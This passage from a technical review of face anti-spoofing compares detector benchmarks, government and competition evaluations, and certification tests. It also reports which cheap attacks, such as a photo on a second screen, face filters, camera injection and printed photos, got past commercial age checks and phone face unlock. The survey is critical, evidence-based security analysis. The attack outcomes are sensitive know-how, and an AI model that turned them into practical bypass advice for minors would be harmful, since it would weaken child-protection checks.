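4. In some spoof pictures, software replaces a few patches with patches from a live face. The network has to classify the individual patches as well as the whole picture, so it has to find evidence in small areas.
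5. In use, the network outputs a probability that the face is live, and the detector compares it with a threshold.

The table gives its HTER on each unfamiliar dataset beside those of earlier detectors.

| Detector | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG (2019) | 17.7% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 27.9% | 23.1% |
| NAS-FAS (2020) | 19.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 16.1% |
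| SSDG (2020) | 7.4% | 10.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| FLIP (2023), with extra data | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| GAC-FAS (2024) | 5.0% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| DINOv2 detector (2026) | 8.9% | 4.5% | 9.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |

Feng and colleagues describe the result as state of the art, but three earlier image-only detectors, including GAC-FAS, have a lower average HTER. The DINOv2 detector's advantage is clearer when training data are scarce. When trained only on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, it had an HTER of 8.3% on CASIA-FASD and 12.1% on OULU-NPU, compared with about 15% on each for the best earlier methods that Feng and colleagues list. Yusuf and colleagues have since reached 2.6% and 8.1% with the same two training sets.

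### Modelling the genuine face

Attackers can always invent another kind of spoof, while genuine faces vary less. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore built a detector, DINOFAS, around a single learned point that represents a typical live face. If $z$ is the feature list for a new picture and $c$ is that point, both scaled to length one, the spoof score is the distance between them:

$$d = \|z - c\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

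Training pulls live faces to within a distance of 0.5, an angle of about 29 degrees, and pushes spoofs beyond 1.6, or about 106 degrees, so the detector still needs examples of spoofs. Its HTER was 14.2% with the distance objective alone. It fell to 9.1% when the researchers added a second branch that learns to identify the type of attack and a penalty that keeps the two branches' features different. The average covers a wide range, from 3.8% on MSU-MFSD to 17.3% on Replay-Attack.

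### Models that explain their verdict

A multimodal language model can describe the evidence for a spoof before it answers. In *From Intuition to Investigation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let such a model use image-analysis tools. The model first gives a quick verdict. When prompted to look again, it can zoom in, run a Fourier transform or compute local binary patterns, the hand-designed measures used by early texture detectors. It can then confirm or change its verdict. Its half total error rate (HTER) under the MICO protocol is 1.3%.

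The model was also trained on CelebA-Spoof alone and tested on 11 other datasets. The second look reduced its average HTER from 10.5% to 7.5%, while FLIP averaged 18.7%. The tools seem to help, although the model also had extra training in how to use them.

A fluent explanation can still be wrong. Yu and Yu's model, for example, mistook glare on a real man's forehead for light from a screen. To discourage such mistakes, Yu and Yu had a larger model check each explanation against the picture and reward evidence that was really there. The average error fell from 28.8% to 27.3% on one unfamiliar dataset and from 43.1% to 40.9% on another. Plain CLIP, which gives no explanations, had errors of 28.2% and 41.0% after training on the same data. Over three training runs, the error on the second dataset ranged from 40.4% to 42.7%, so the improvement there is not much larger than the variation between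 runs.

On that second dataset, MSU-MFSD, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an error of only 5.7%, also after training on CelebA-Spoof. Their model had tools and different training, but the threshold may explain part of the gap. Yu and Yu's model outputs "genuine" or "spoof", while Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate errors from their model's underlying scores, which allows them to adjust the cut-off. A detector can rank new pictures in nearly the right order and still misclassify some because its cut-off is too high or too low.

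### New attack species

The four MICO datasets contain mostly prints and screen replays, so a low HTER means a detector recognises familiar attacks in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one of these datasets and tested them on two newer ones, SiW-Mv2 and HQ-WMCA, which add unfamiliar attacks using masks, mannequins, makeup and objects that cover only part of the face.

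Jiang and colleagues' own detector did best, with an average HTER of about 22% on both. FoundPAD, an adapted version of CLIP, had 49% and 48%, although its HTER under the MICO protocol is only about 10%. Training on one dataset instead of three explains a small part of this increase, since Yusuf and colleagues report an average of 15% to 17% when FoundPAD is trained on one old dataset and tested on another. The new attack species and the accompanying new recording conditions probably account for most of the rest. However, Jiang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and a result so close to guessing could also mean that they had not set it up well.

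Jiang and colleagues based their own detector on the idea that a new attack often combines familiar clues. For example, a silicone mask may have the odd reflections of a screen and the missing skin texture of a print. The results partly support this. After training on CASIA-FASD, the detector had error rates below 3% for most attack species in SiW-Mv2, with the mistakes concentrated in makeup and novelty glasses. But its overall HTER was 10.1% with that training set and 29.4% with Replay-Attack. Jiang and colleagues also seem to have chosen the number of clues, eight, using results from the CASIA-FASD test, where four clues gave 16.8% and twelve gave 15.6%. The 10.1% therefore probably understates the detector's error.

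In an easier test, a detector trains on 13 of the 14 spoof types in SiW-Mv2 and is tested on the remaining one. The table gives the half total error rate (HTER) for some of the types left out.

| Species left out of training | DINOFAS | Yusuf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Half mask | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Impersonation makeup | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Cosmetic makeup | 6.3% | 3.5% |
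| Makeup that hides identity | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Novelty glasses | 19.6% | 11.6% |
| Screen replay | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| Paper print | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.3% | 3.4% |

These averages are far below 22% because the training data come from the same collection and include attacks similar to the type left out. For example, training on half masks and transparent masks helps a detector recognise silicone ones. Makeup that hides identity remains difficult, with an HTER of 12.5%. Because HTER averages the rates of missed attacks and rejected genuine users, this could mean that the detector missed a quarter of these attacks and rejected no genuine users. Of the attacks tested, this one is the closest to a teenager's disguise at an age gate, since the face under the makeup is live.

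Realistic masks from an unfamiliar dataset are even harder to detect. The tool-using model had an HTER of 18.0% on HiFiMask, a dataset of high-fidelity masks. Its HTER was 14.5% on OULU-NPU, which contains only prints and replays, so new recording conditions can cause nearly as many errors as new attacks.

### Limits of the benchmark

Two of the MICO datasets date from 2012, one from 2015 and the last from 2017, and phone cameras and screens have improved a good deal since. The best scores are also too close to compare reliably. With CelebA-Spoof as extra training data, the detector by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reaches 1.2%, against 1.3% for the tool-using model. MSU-MFSD has only 279 videos of 35 people, and about 70 of those videos are genuine. Misclassifying one more genuine video raises the HTER on that dataset by at least 0.7 points and the four-dataset average by almost 0.2, more than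 the difference between the two detectors.

Many papers, including those by Feng and colleagues and by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, set the threshold where the two error rates are equal on the test set. A website's operator cannot do this, because they don't know which visitors are attackers. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data instead, FLIP's HTER rose from 3.0% to 4.4%, and their own detector's rose from 2.1% to 2.3%. With a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of attacks, FLIP rejected 8% of genuine presentations on average and 20% on MSU-MFSD.

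The "unseen" dataset can also influence the result through model selection. Yusuf and colleagues used labelled examples from its development portion to choose which version of their model to test, although they did not train on it. They disclose this, but the labels still gave them information that an operator facing a new attack would lack. Competitions such as LivDet-Face reduce this problem because the organisers run the tests.

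People made the prints and recorded the replays in these datasets years before most of the detectors tested on them existed, and nobody changed the paper, the lighting or the angle after a failed attempt. An HTER of 1% therefore measures a detector's errors only on those recordings. An attacker who adapts to the detector could succeed far more often.

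## Government evaluations and laboratory certification

Researchers who test their own detectors choose the data and often the threshold. Independent testers prevent this by running each detector themselves on attacks its developers have not seen. Two US government agencies and an academic competition have compared many detectors this way. Commercial laboratories test single products under contract and certify those that pass.

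### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

In early 2023, NIST invited developers worldwide to submit software that detects presentation attacks in ordinary colour pictures. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran them on about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine types. The software received a previously captured picture or video, so it could not prompt the user, flash a light or read a depth sensor. The test therefore covers only some of the defences in use.

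For the results below, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures, then counted the impersonation attacks it missed. An operator can set its own threshold in much the same way, because nearly all its visitors are genuine. NIST named only the attack types that several developers' algorithms could already detect well, to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks.

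| Attack type | Pictures | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Print or screen, edges and hands out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 59% |

The tenth-best of the 82 algorithms missed 59% of the type 4 attacks. The 72 ranked below it did no better, so the median algorithm missed at least 59%.

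No algorithm was best on every type of attack. One from the vendor ID R&D caught every ordinary print and screen attack but missed 42% of attacks of type 4 and 42% of type 7. CyberLink's algorithm did best on those two types but was not among the ten best on prints and screens. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four good algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

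Some detectors also seem to have relied on what surrounded the face. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics missed no prints or screens when the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were visible. When the same pictures were cropped to hide those details, it fell out of the top ten, which means it missed about 6% or more.

NIST separately tested 27 of the algorithms on detecting *evasion*, in which a person tries not to be recognised. It reused its impersonation pictures for this task, since someone who looks like another person no longer looks like themselves. CyberLink's algorithm missed 13% of type 4 attacks when detecting impersonation and 63% of the same pictures when detecting evasion. For silicone masks, its miss rate rose from 1% to 60%. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers built the two functions to catch different attacks. A buyer therefore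 needs to know whether a good test result applies to impersonation or evasion.

### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security has run two tests of *remote identity validation*, in which people prove who they are online with a selfie and an identity document. Unlike tests on stored pictures, both included the camera and the user. *Active* systems control how the picture is taken and usually prompt the user to do something, while *passive* systems analyse an existing picture.

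The first test, in 2024, had 661 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* and *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The second, in 2025, had 645 volunteers, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports the results.

| | Active, 2024 | Passive, 2024 | Active, 2025 | Passive, 2025 |
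|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 6 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Met the limit for rejecting genuine users | 0 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Stopped every attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In 2024, the median active system rejected 15% of genuine users and the worst rejected 59%. Active systems made errors with 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive system rejected no genuine users, but the worst rejected 38%. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used prints or screens, and the worst missed 88%.

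Homeland Security sorts attacks into three classes, according to one vendor's account of the 2025 test (Paravision, 2026). Class A covers cheap attacks such as prints and screen replays, class B covers moderate ones such as masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covers those that need special equipment or a larger budget. In 2024 the department tested each of the six active systems on two kinds of phone. Ten of the 12 combinations of system and phone missed fewer than 3% of class A attacks, but only six did so for classes B and C.

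Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the limit for missed attacks in 2025. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected 0.5% of genuine users. According to Paravision, the next-best passive system missed eight times as many attacks, or about 14%.

Costlier attacks are not always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system stopped every class C attack in 2025. Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the overall limit, so Aware's must have missed too many of the cheaper attacks.

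The 2024 and 2025 results are hard to compare. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024. In 2025, an Idemia system missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. It met all the department's limits that year, but both error rates were above the 3% limits set for 2024. The attacks may have become harder, or the product may have changed.

**Poor light and unsupervised selfies.** In 2024, the passive systems judged selfies taken in good light under staff supervision. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how passive systems perform without good light or supervision. The researchers photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran nine commercial passive systems on the pictures. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users.

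In office light with staff guidance, seven of the nine systems kept rejections below 3% on every phone. Four did so when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in dim light. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of the iPhone pictures and 4% of the Samsung ones. In a statistical model of all nine systems, a typical BPCER of 1.4% rose to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light.

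Howard and colleagues tested no attacks, so their study gives no direct evidence about security. But if customers complain about rejections at night, an operator may loosen the threshold, which would let more attacks through.

### Nine attack types at LivDet-Face 2024

LivDet-Face is a competition that Clarkson University in the United States and the Idiap Research Institute organise. Unlike NIST, the organisers name every type of attack they use. Igene, Hossain and colleagues, in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, list nine for 2024:

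- paper prints
- screen replays
- half-face cloth masks
- low-quality 3D masks
- high-quality 3D masks
- silicone masks
- bobblehead figures
- faces projected onto a flat surface
- faces projected onto a blank 3D mask

The organisers supplied no training set and announced the threshold in advance. Nine algorithms then judged 15,277 pictures of attacks and 2,235 genuine ones.

| Algorithm | Attacks missed, average | Attacks missed, worst type | Genuine pictures rejected |
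|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (anonymous) | 8.5% | 35.1% (flat projection) | 1.3% |
| IDLiveFace, second | 0.5% | 2.4% (prints) | 10.6% |
| Median of all nine | 2.1% | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| UNLJ-FRI-FE, last | 5.2% | 28.6% (cloth masks) | 98.3% |

The organisers ranked entries by the mean of the first and last columns. The winner missed more attacks than seven of the other eight algorithms, but it came first because it rejected so few genuine pictures. A bank would probably prefer IDLiveFace. The last-placed entry caught most attacks, but only by rejecting nearly everybody.

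Screen replays make up 56% of the attack pictures, so an algorithm can do badly on a rarer type with little effect on its average. Igene and colleagues single out flat projections and prints as especially difficult, but in their results the median algorithm missed only 1.4% of flat projections and 3.5% of prints. Bobbleheads had the highest median miss rate, 10%, but the 90 bobblehead pictures show figures of only five people, and three of the nine algorithms came from one team.

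The same anonymous entrant won the video contest, missing 6.1% of attacks overall and 27% of flat projections. A team from West Virginia University entered three versions of a method that checks for a pulse, which a silicone mask should lack, but all three missed 58.6% of the silicone masks. That figure fits 17 out of 29 videos but no whole number out of the 141 in the dataset, so the sample may have been very small.

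The only hardware entry, from the German firm Dermalog, combined depth and thermal cameras. It accepted all 33 genuine presentations and missed five of 80 attacks. All five were 3D masks, including three of the ten high-quality ones. Igene and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to masks at body temperature.

### What a certificate means

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard that defines APCER and BPCER, sets out how to test PAD and report the results. The tester has to describe the attacks and the people involved, and give an APCER for each species. The standard does not set a maximum error rate, specify which species to include, or define levels. When a vendor advertises "ISO 30107-3 Level 2", the level is a laboratory's own grade.

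The best-known grades come from iBeta, a testing laboratory in Colorado. In an April 2026 letter about a Vietnamese product, Face Spoof Guard, iBeta (2026) explains that Level 1 testers use only simple, readily available methods to make artefacts. The people whose faces are copied cooperate by supplying good photographs and videos. Testers alternate one genuine presentation with three attacks until they have made 150 attacks with one type of artefact or spent eight hours on it.

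Face Spoof Guard stopped all 900 attacks in iBeta's test, which used only one phone, an iPhone 11, and iBeta found it in compliance with Level 1. The BPCER, the rate at which the product wrongly rejected genuine users, is not in iBeta's letter but in a separate report.

Level 2 tests "more advanced" attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti confirms compliance for MyFace liveness tool with iBeta PAD retests*. Some laboratories now offer a third level for attacks that take great skill and resources. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes login without passwords, uses lettered levels in its scheme. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers remote identity checks as well as login devices, and its levels A and B include deepfake videos.

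### Zero errors in 100 attacks

BixeLab, another testing laboratory, awarded a Level 3 pass to a liveness product from Oz Forensics in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* reports that the test included 100 attacks, using four species of artefact that imitated five consenting people, and 50 genuine presentations by ten people. The product made no errors, so both APCER and BPCER were 0%.

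A result of zero in a small test is compatible with a true error rate well above zero. If the product misses a share $p$ of such attacks, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ attacks is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

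The limit is 3.0% for the 100 attacks and 5.8% for the 50 genuine presentations. If BixeLab divided the attacks evenly, it tested each species 25 times, and the limit for any one species is 11.3%. A product that let through one silicone mask in ten would still have a 7% chance of stopping 25 in a row.

These limits assume that the result of one attack gives no information about the next. That is doubtful when all 100 attacks copy the same five faces. If a detector is weak on a certain skin tone or face shape, it will tend to fail repeatedly on one person and not at all on another. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of independent attacks, where $m$ is the number of attacks per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person:

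$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 attacks per person and a modest correlation of 0.2, the 100 attacks carry as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 13%. At the extreme, if the detector either always or never fails on a given face, the test amounts to five trials, and the detector could fail on up to 45% of faces. BixeLab does not report the correlation, so the true limit lies between 3% and 45%.

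The same problem affects BPCER. If a product consistently rejects certain people, a test with ten users could easily include none of them. When all ten are accepted, the upper limit for the share of people the product rejects is still 26%. One vendor's results suggest that this matters. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a press release, states that Identy.io's technology accepted no attacks and rejected no genuine users in iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests. In Homeland Security's larger test, the technology again stopped every attack, but it rejected 3.4% of genuine users on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones.

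More attacks narrow the range. With iBeta's 150 attacks per species, the limit for one species is 2.0% if the attacks are independent. But this applies only to the simple artefacts of Level 1. Tests with paper prints do not measure how a product handles silicone masks, however many prints are used.

The testing laboratory BixeLab warns that people often compare or summarise Level 3 results "outside the conditions under which they were generated", according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*. In BixeLab's view, a result holds for the attacks and method used and the product version tested. A "0%" reported without those details is therefore of little use to a buyer. BixeLab also says that vendors build assurance through repeated evaluations.

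### The Australian trial

Australia's government funded a trial of age-check technology in 2025, before the country's minimum age for social media took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, led it. Thirteen age-estimation vendors took part, and the trial measured accuracy in more than 27,000 tests of face images.

The Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) covered spoofing in little depth. According to its test report on the vendor IDMission, testers checked PAD features by hand in a laboratory. The spoofing chapter of the trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) lists each vendor's defences and certificates but gives neither the number of attacks nor an APCER. It still concludes that the systems showed "robust resilience to known presentation threats". Without error rates, readers cannot compare the best system with a typical one or identify the worst attack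 species.

The listed providers differ widely in their spoofing defences and in how these were tested. Yoti and IDMission had iBeta Level 2 certificates, Verifymy claimed to follow the ISO/IEC standard, and Luciditi had only done its own testing. Rigr AI's basic model had no defences against spoofing, which left the website to add them. The list describes Persona's liveness detection as "in development", but the trial's report on Persona (Age Assurance Technology Trial, 2025) lists iBeta certificates for Levels 1 and 2.

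Vendors' accuracy claims need to be tested. The volume gives IDMission's average error as less than a year, but on the same page reports that laboratory and school tests found an error above 4.5 years. The trial published no comparable check of vendors' claims about spoofing.

### Disguises and the rules for age checks

No attack named in these evaluations involves a live teenager wearing makeup or a drawn-on moustache. LivDet-Face used only objects, and the examples in Homeland Security's three classes are all objects too. iBeta's Level 1 consists of artefacts that copy a real person, and BixeLab's attacks imitated five chosen people. The Australian chapter lists photographs, recorded videos and digitally altered faces. NIST's undisclosed evasion attacks could include makeup, but even then the results would show only whether software detected the makeup, not whether the makeup raised the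 age estimate.

A PAD certificate is still relevant to an age gate, because a child can hold up a photograph of an adult to the camera. Covering disguises as well would require testing the age estimator itself on the same people before and after they put on a disguise.

The international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566, does not yet settle how to assess resistance to spoofing. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) on Yoti lists the five properties required by Part 1, a framework: functionality, performance, privacy, security and acceptability. Resistance to spoofing belongs under security. Part 2, on technical approaches, and Part 3, on analysis and comparison, were still drafts in March 2026, according to Allgrove of Ingenium, quoted in Biometric Update.

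In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom issued guidance in 2025 that requires age checks to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. For a check to be robust, Ofcom expects services to counter workarounds that are easily accessible to children. A drawn-on moustache seems to be one of these, since it needs only a pen. But Ofcom set no maximum error rate for such attacks, so each service has to decide how much testing is enough.

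## Security tests of age checks and phone face unlock in use

Certification laboratories test a product as its vendor submits it. A website then decides which checks to use, how many tries to allow and what happens after a failure, so its visitors may face a weaker check than the one the laboratory tested. Testing the live service shows how the product performs with the website's choices in place.

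Academics have attacked commercial face checks for a decade. Xu, Price and colleagues succeeded with virtual heads in 2016, and Li, Wang and colleagues did so with deepfakes in 2022. In June 2026, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari of Politecnico di Milano published *X-rated Compliance Theater*, which they believe is the first security test of the age checks that laws now require on adult websites.

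### Screen attacks on ten age-check providers

The researchers took the 100 most visited adult sites in each of Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Removing duplicates and sites of other kinds, such as dating services, left 154. They visited every site through a connection in each country, and found age checks on 69 sites when visiting from the UK, 38 from France, seven from Germany and four from Italy. Selfie age estimation was the most common method, available on 60 of the 69 British versions and 36 of the 38 French ones. Fifteen outside companies supplied the checks, and ten offered selfie age estimation.

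The researchers first completed each provider's check honestly. They then pointed the phone's camera at a second screen showing various kinds of adult face, and counted the attack as successful if they passed the check within three attempts.

| Shown on the screen | Providers that accepted it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Still photograph | 4 |
| Video game character | 4 |
| Live video with an ageing, beard or mask filter | 4 |
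| Real-time face swap | 3 |
| Three-dimensional face model | 5 |
| Recorded video | 5 |
| At least one of these | 5 |

Camera injection passed more providers, nine of the ten in one form and seven in another, and no provider withstood everything the researchers tried.

Five of the ten providers stopped every attack shown on a screen. Four accepted nearly all of them, including a still photograph, the simplest attack. The remaining provider accepted only the face model and the recorded video. The five that accepted at least one of these attacks ranged from widely used companies to one that the researchers found on a single British site. Some sites ran their own age check instead of buying one, and it had no liveness test and accepted every attack.

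The age estimators may have worked perfectly throughout, since nearly everything on the screen looked like an adult. The failures were in presentation attack detection (PAD). The researchers who used the beard and ageing filters were adults, so the result shows that four providers failed to detect a screen, not that a filter can make a 15-year-old look 18. Using game characters was a trick that news reports had already described in 2025.

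Counting a success within three attempts makes the results rather coarse. If a PAD system misses a share $p$ of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

A system that misses 20% of attacks would fail this test 49% of the time, since one success in three attempts is enough to fail it. A system that blocks all three attacks could still have a miss rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is stronger for the five providers that stopped every kind of screen attack, because they withstood several sets of attempts.

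Real attackers may get more or fewer tries than this. The British regulator Ofcom collected data from 32 services for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) and found that 11 of them withdraw a method after repeated failures.

An age buffer sends many users to a second check, often of an identity document. Eight of the 15 providers accepted documents, and four of those eight let through obvious fakes. The two that also compared a selfie with the portrait on the document did not let the fakes through. At some providers, a teenager whom the age estimator correctly stops could therefore get an easier check next.

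Shared accounts create the same problem as a stand-in, since one adult's genuine check lets somebody else in. Lavermicocca and colleagues could test this on 15 sites, and 13 let the same verified account stream on two devices at once. Ten other sites asked for a new age check at every visit, which largely prevents sharing. One provider scans the user's face again when someone reuses an account, which also resists sharing but apparently requires the provider to keep biometric data about visitors to adult websites.

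### Inferring the defences from outside

The researchers could see only what each provider asked the user to do and whether the check passed. All ten providers asked for some movement. Four asked the user to turn their head or change their expression, and the other six mainly asked the user to move closer to the camera or further away. Screen attacks passed the checks of all four providers in the first group but only one of the six in the second.

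Lavermicocca and colleagues partly blame predictable prompts. The three providers that asked for a change of expression always asked for the same one, so an attacker could know in advance what response to show. But a still photograph also passed the checks of all four providers that asked for a head turn or an expression. A photograph can do neither, so the software was almost certainly not checking the response. If so, randomising the prompts would not have helped.

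It is less clear why the distance prompts did better, but perspective may be the reason. If a face moves from 40 cm to 20 cm from the camera, the nose doubles in size in the image, while ears 10 cm further back grow by only two-thirds. When a face shown on a flat screen moves closer, all its parts grow by the same proportion. Nobody outside these companies knows whether their software checks for this, and with only ten providers, the pattern could easily come from some other difference between them.

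Random prompts need testing too. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study from Brno University of Technology, reports that commercial services often choose their prompts by intuition. The study tested random gestures against live face swaps in 108 genuine and attack sessions and found cases where a gesture gave little or no benefit.

Two of the ten age-check providers flashed random colours at the user and looked for the reflection, and both stopped every screen attack. In one of the other settings, the flashes also defeated replayed recordings, because a recording can't contain colours chosen after it was made. They were not enough when the attacker controlled the whole video stream during the check, which is consistent with the original *Face Flashing* design's assumption that nobody has tampered with the camera. The screen results give the method only limited support, because five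 of the ten providers stopped every screen attack, and both of these would be among those five 22% of the time even if the flashes made no difference.

All these explanations are guesses made without seeing inside the system. A rejection could come from PAD, an image quality check, a check on the device or a temporary fault, and the tester sees the same error message in each case. Acceptances are much stronger evidence, because the researchers got in when they should not have, whatever the reason.

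### Printed photographs and phone face unlock

Consumer organisations run a simpler test on phones. They enrol an owner's face, then hold a printed photograph of it up to the locked phone.

Speight, of the British organisation Which?, reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that a printed photograph unlocked 133 of the 208 phones tested between October 2022 and early 2026. An earlier Which? press release, *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, put the figure at 19 of 48 phones. The Dutch organisation Consumentenbond found a similar problem. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) gives Consumentenbond's latest result, from July 2026, and Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* covers its 2019 test.

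| Organisation | Phones tested | Number | Unlocked with a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond | 2019 | 110 | 42 (38%) |
| Which? | August 2022 to 2023 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Which? | October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 (64%) |
| Consumentenbond | Since June 2023 and still on sale in July 2026 | 133 | 92 (69%) |

The two recent results are not fully independent, because some models, such as the OnePlus 15, appear in both. They also count models, so a best-selling iPhone carries the same weight as an obscure budget phone. The share of phones in use that a photograph would unlock could be quite different.

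Face unlock seems to have got worse since 2019, at least across the range of models on sale. This may be because better matchers are also easier to fool with a photograph, as Ibsen and colleagues suggest. The share of phones that failed Which? tests rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025. The laboratory tested roughly 60 phones a year, so the fall in 2025 could simply reflect which models it happened to test.

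Most Android phones use only the ordinary front camera for face unlock. Apple's Face ID and the 3D systems on some of Honor's "Pro" phones also measure depth, so they can reject a flat print. Price is a poor guide to which phones have this protection. TechCentral.ie lists a €1,300 Oppo and a €1,250 Samsung among the phones that failed.

Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 resisted the photographs without a depth sensor, using an ordinary camera and machine learning. Speight notes that they meet Class 3, Android's highest security class for biometrics, which makes them acceptable for banking and payments. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones also passed, although the S25 range had failed.

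A pass in the consumer tests means only that the phone resisted a printed photograph. Chen, Lyu and colleagues often used high-fidelity masks to unlock devices that had all resisted flat attacks. Those devices were evidently better protected against photographs than most phones in the consumer tests. Like the age-check tests, the consumer tests are coarse. Speight does not say how many times each phone was tested, so a phone that opened once and one that opened every time may both count as failures.

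Several manufacturers do not dispute the weakness. Honor told Which? that photographs, videos or silicone masks can trick two-dimensional systems, and that it offers face unlock for convenience. Fairphone said its face unlock is in Android's lowest class, so the operating system does not let financial apps use it. Motorola's phones require a code after a restart or four hours of inactivity.

These limits protect payments better than they protect private information. A thief who gets past the lock screen can still read messages and use the owner's email to reset other passwords. Which? therefore wants a prominent warning during setup, and it does not recommend phones that fail the test and lack one. Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, argues that a phone should have good face recognition or none.

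### From one bypass to a success rate

One successful attack proves that an age check can fail, but it is little help in estimating how many people get through. That also depends on how many people try, which attack they choose and how well they carry it out. For example, a check that a photograph always defeats may let through fewer children than a stronger check if hardly any of them think of using a photograph, but a way to beat the stronger check spreads through a school.

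Operators can't tell from their records how often spoofs succeed, because a successful spoof is recorded as an adult. Ofcom reports that 58% of users who completed facial age estimation were estimated to be 18 or over. That figure may include an unknown number of children who held up a picture.

The Milan researchers also differed from the people age checks are meant to stop. To avoid involving minors, they used only their own faces and other material that didn't require anyone else's personal data. As security specialists, they were probably better attackers than most teenagers, although a child needs little skill to use a parent's photograph and a second screen. They did not test makeup, drawn-on facial hair, paper prints or worn masks. How well live age checks resist a disguised teenager therefore remains untested, even though disguises worked well against research models.

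In *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, McIlroy-Young (2025) had predicted that users would easily get around such checks, based on the record of face recognition and exam-monitoring software rather than new tests. McIlroy-Young expected that a printed image probably would not pass even a simple age check, but that a video might. This was too generous to the providers, because four of the ten later accepted a still photograph on a screen.

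### Deterring casual access

Defenders of age checks often argue that the checks need only stop children who stumble on adult material or make little effort to find it. A determined 17-year-old, they say, will get in somehow, just as some get served in bars. Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge this argument but reply that adults also lose some privacy, because the checks collect faces and documents from people who visit pornographic sites, and that this loss is hard to justify if the checks are easy to avoid.

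In March 2026, three months before the Milan study, the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body, responded to an open letter from more than 400 academics. AVPA (2026) argues that public policy aims at "harm reduction, not theoretical invulnerability", and that no safeguard achieves perfect compliance. It also says that fake beards and static photographs cannot easily defeat age estimation that meets recognised technical benchmarks.

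The harm-reduction argument is a reasonable answer to attacks that take technical skill, but a weaker one to showing the camera a photograph on a second screen, which takes very little. Either the four providers that accepted a photograph did not meet the benchmarks, or meeting them in a laboratory did not protect the live service. The claim about beards has even less support, since the published certification tests do not cover disguises.

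Ofcom concludes that age checks are deterring children from individual sites and that circumvention "appears low", but warns that children may under-report it. Part of its evidence comes from software that recorded the browsing of 8- to 14-year-olds. Five children visited pornographic sites both before and after the checks came in, and their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. The sample is very small, but the checks seem to have deterred these children from using Pornhub. Some looked elsewhere, including a 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub before the checks and went to 25 different sites afterwards.

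This evidence suggests that an imperfect age check can still reduce access. It does not show that the checks resist spoofing, because a child who leaves within seconds has not tried to fool the camera.

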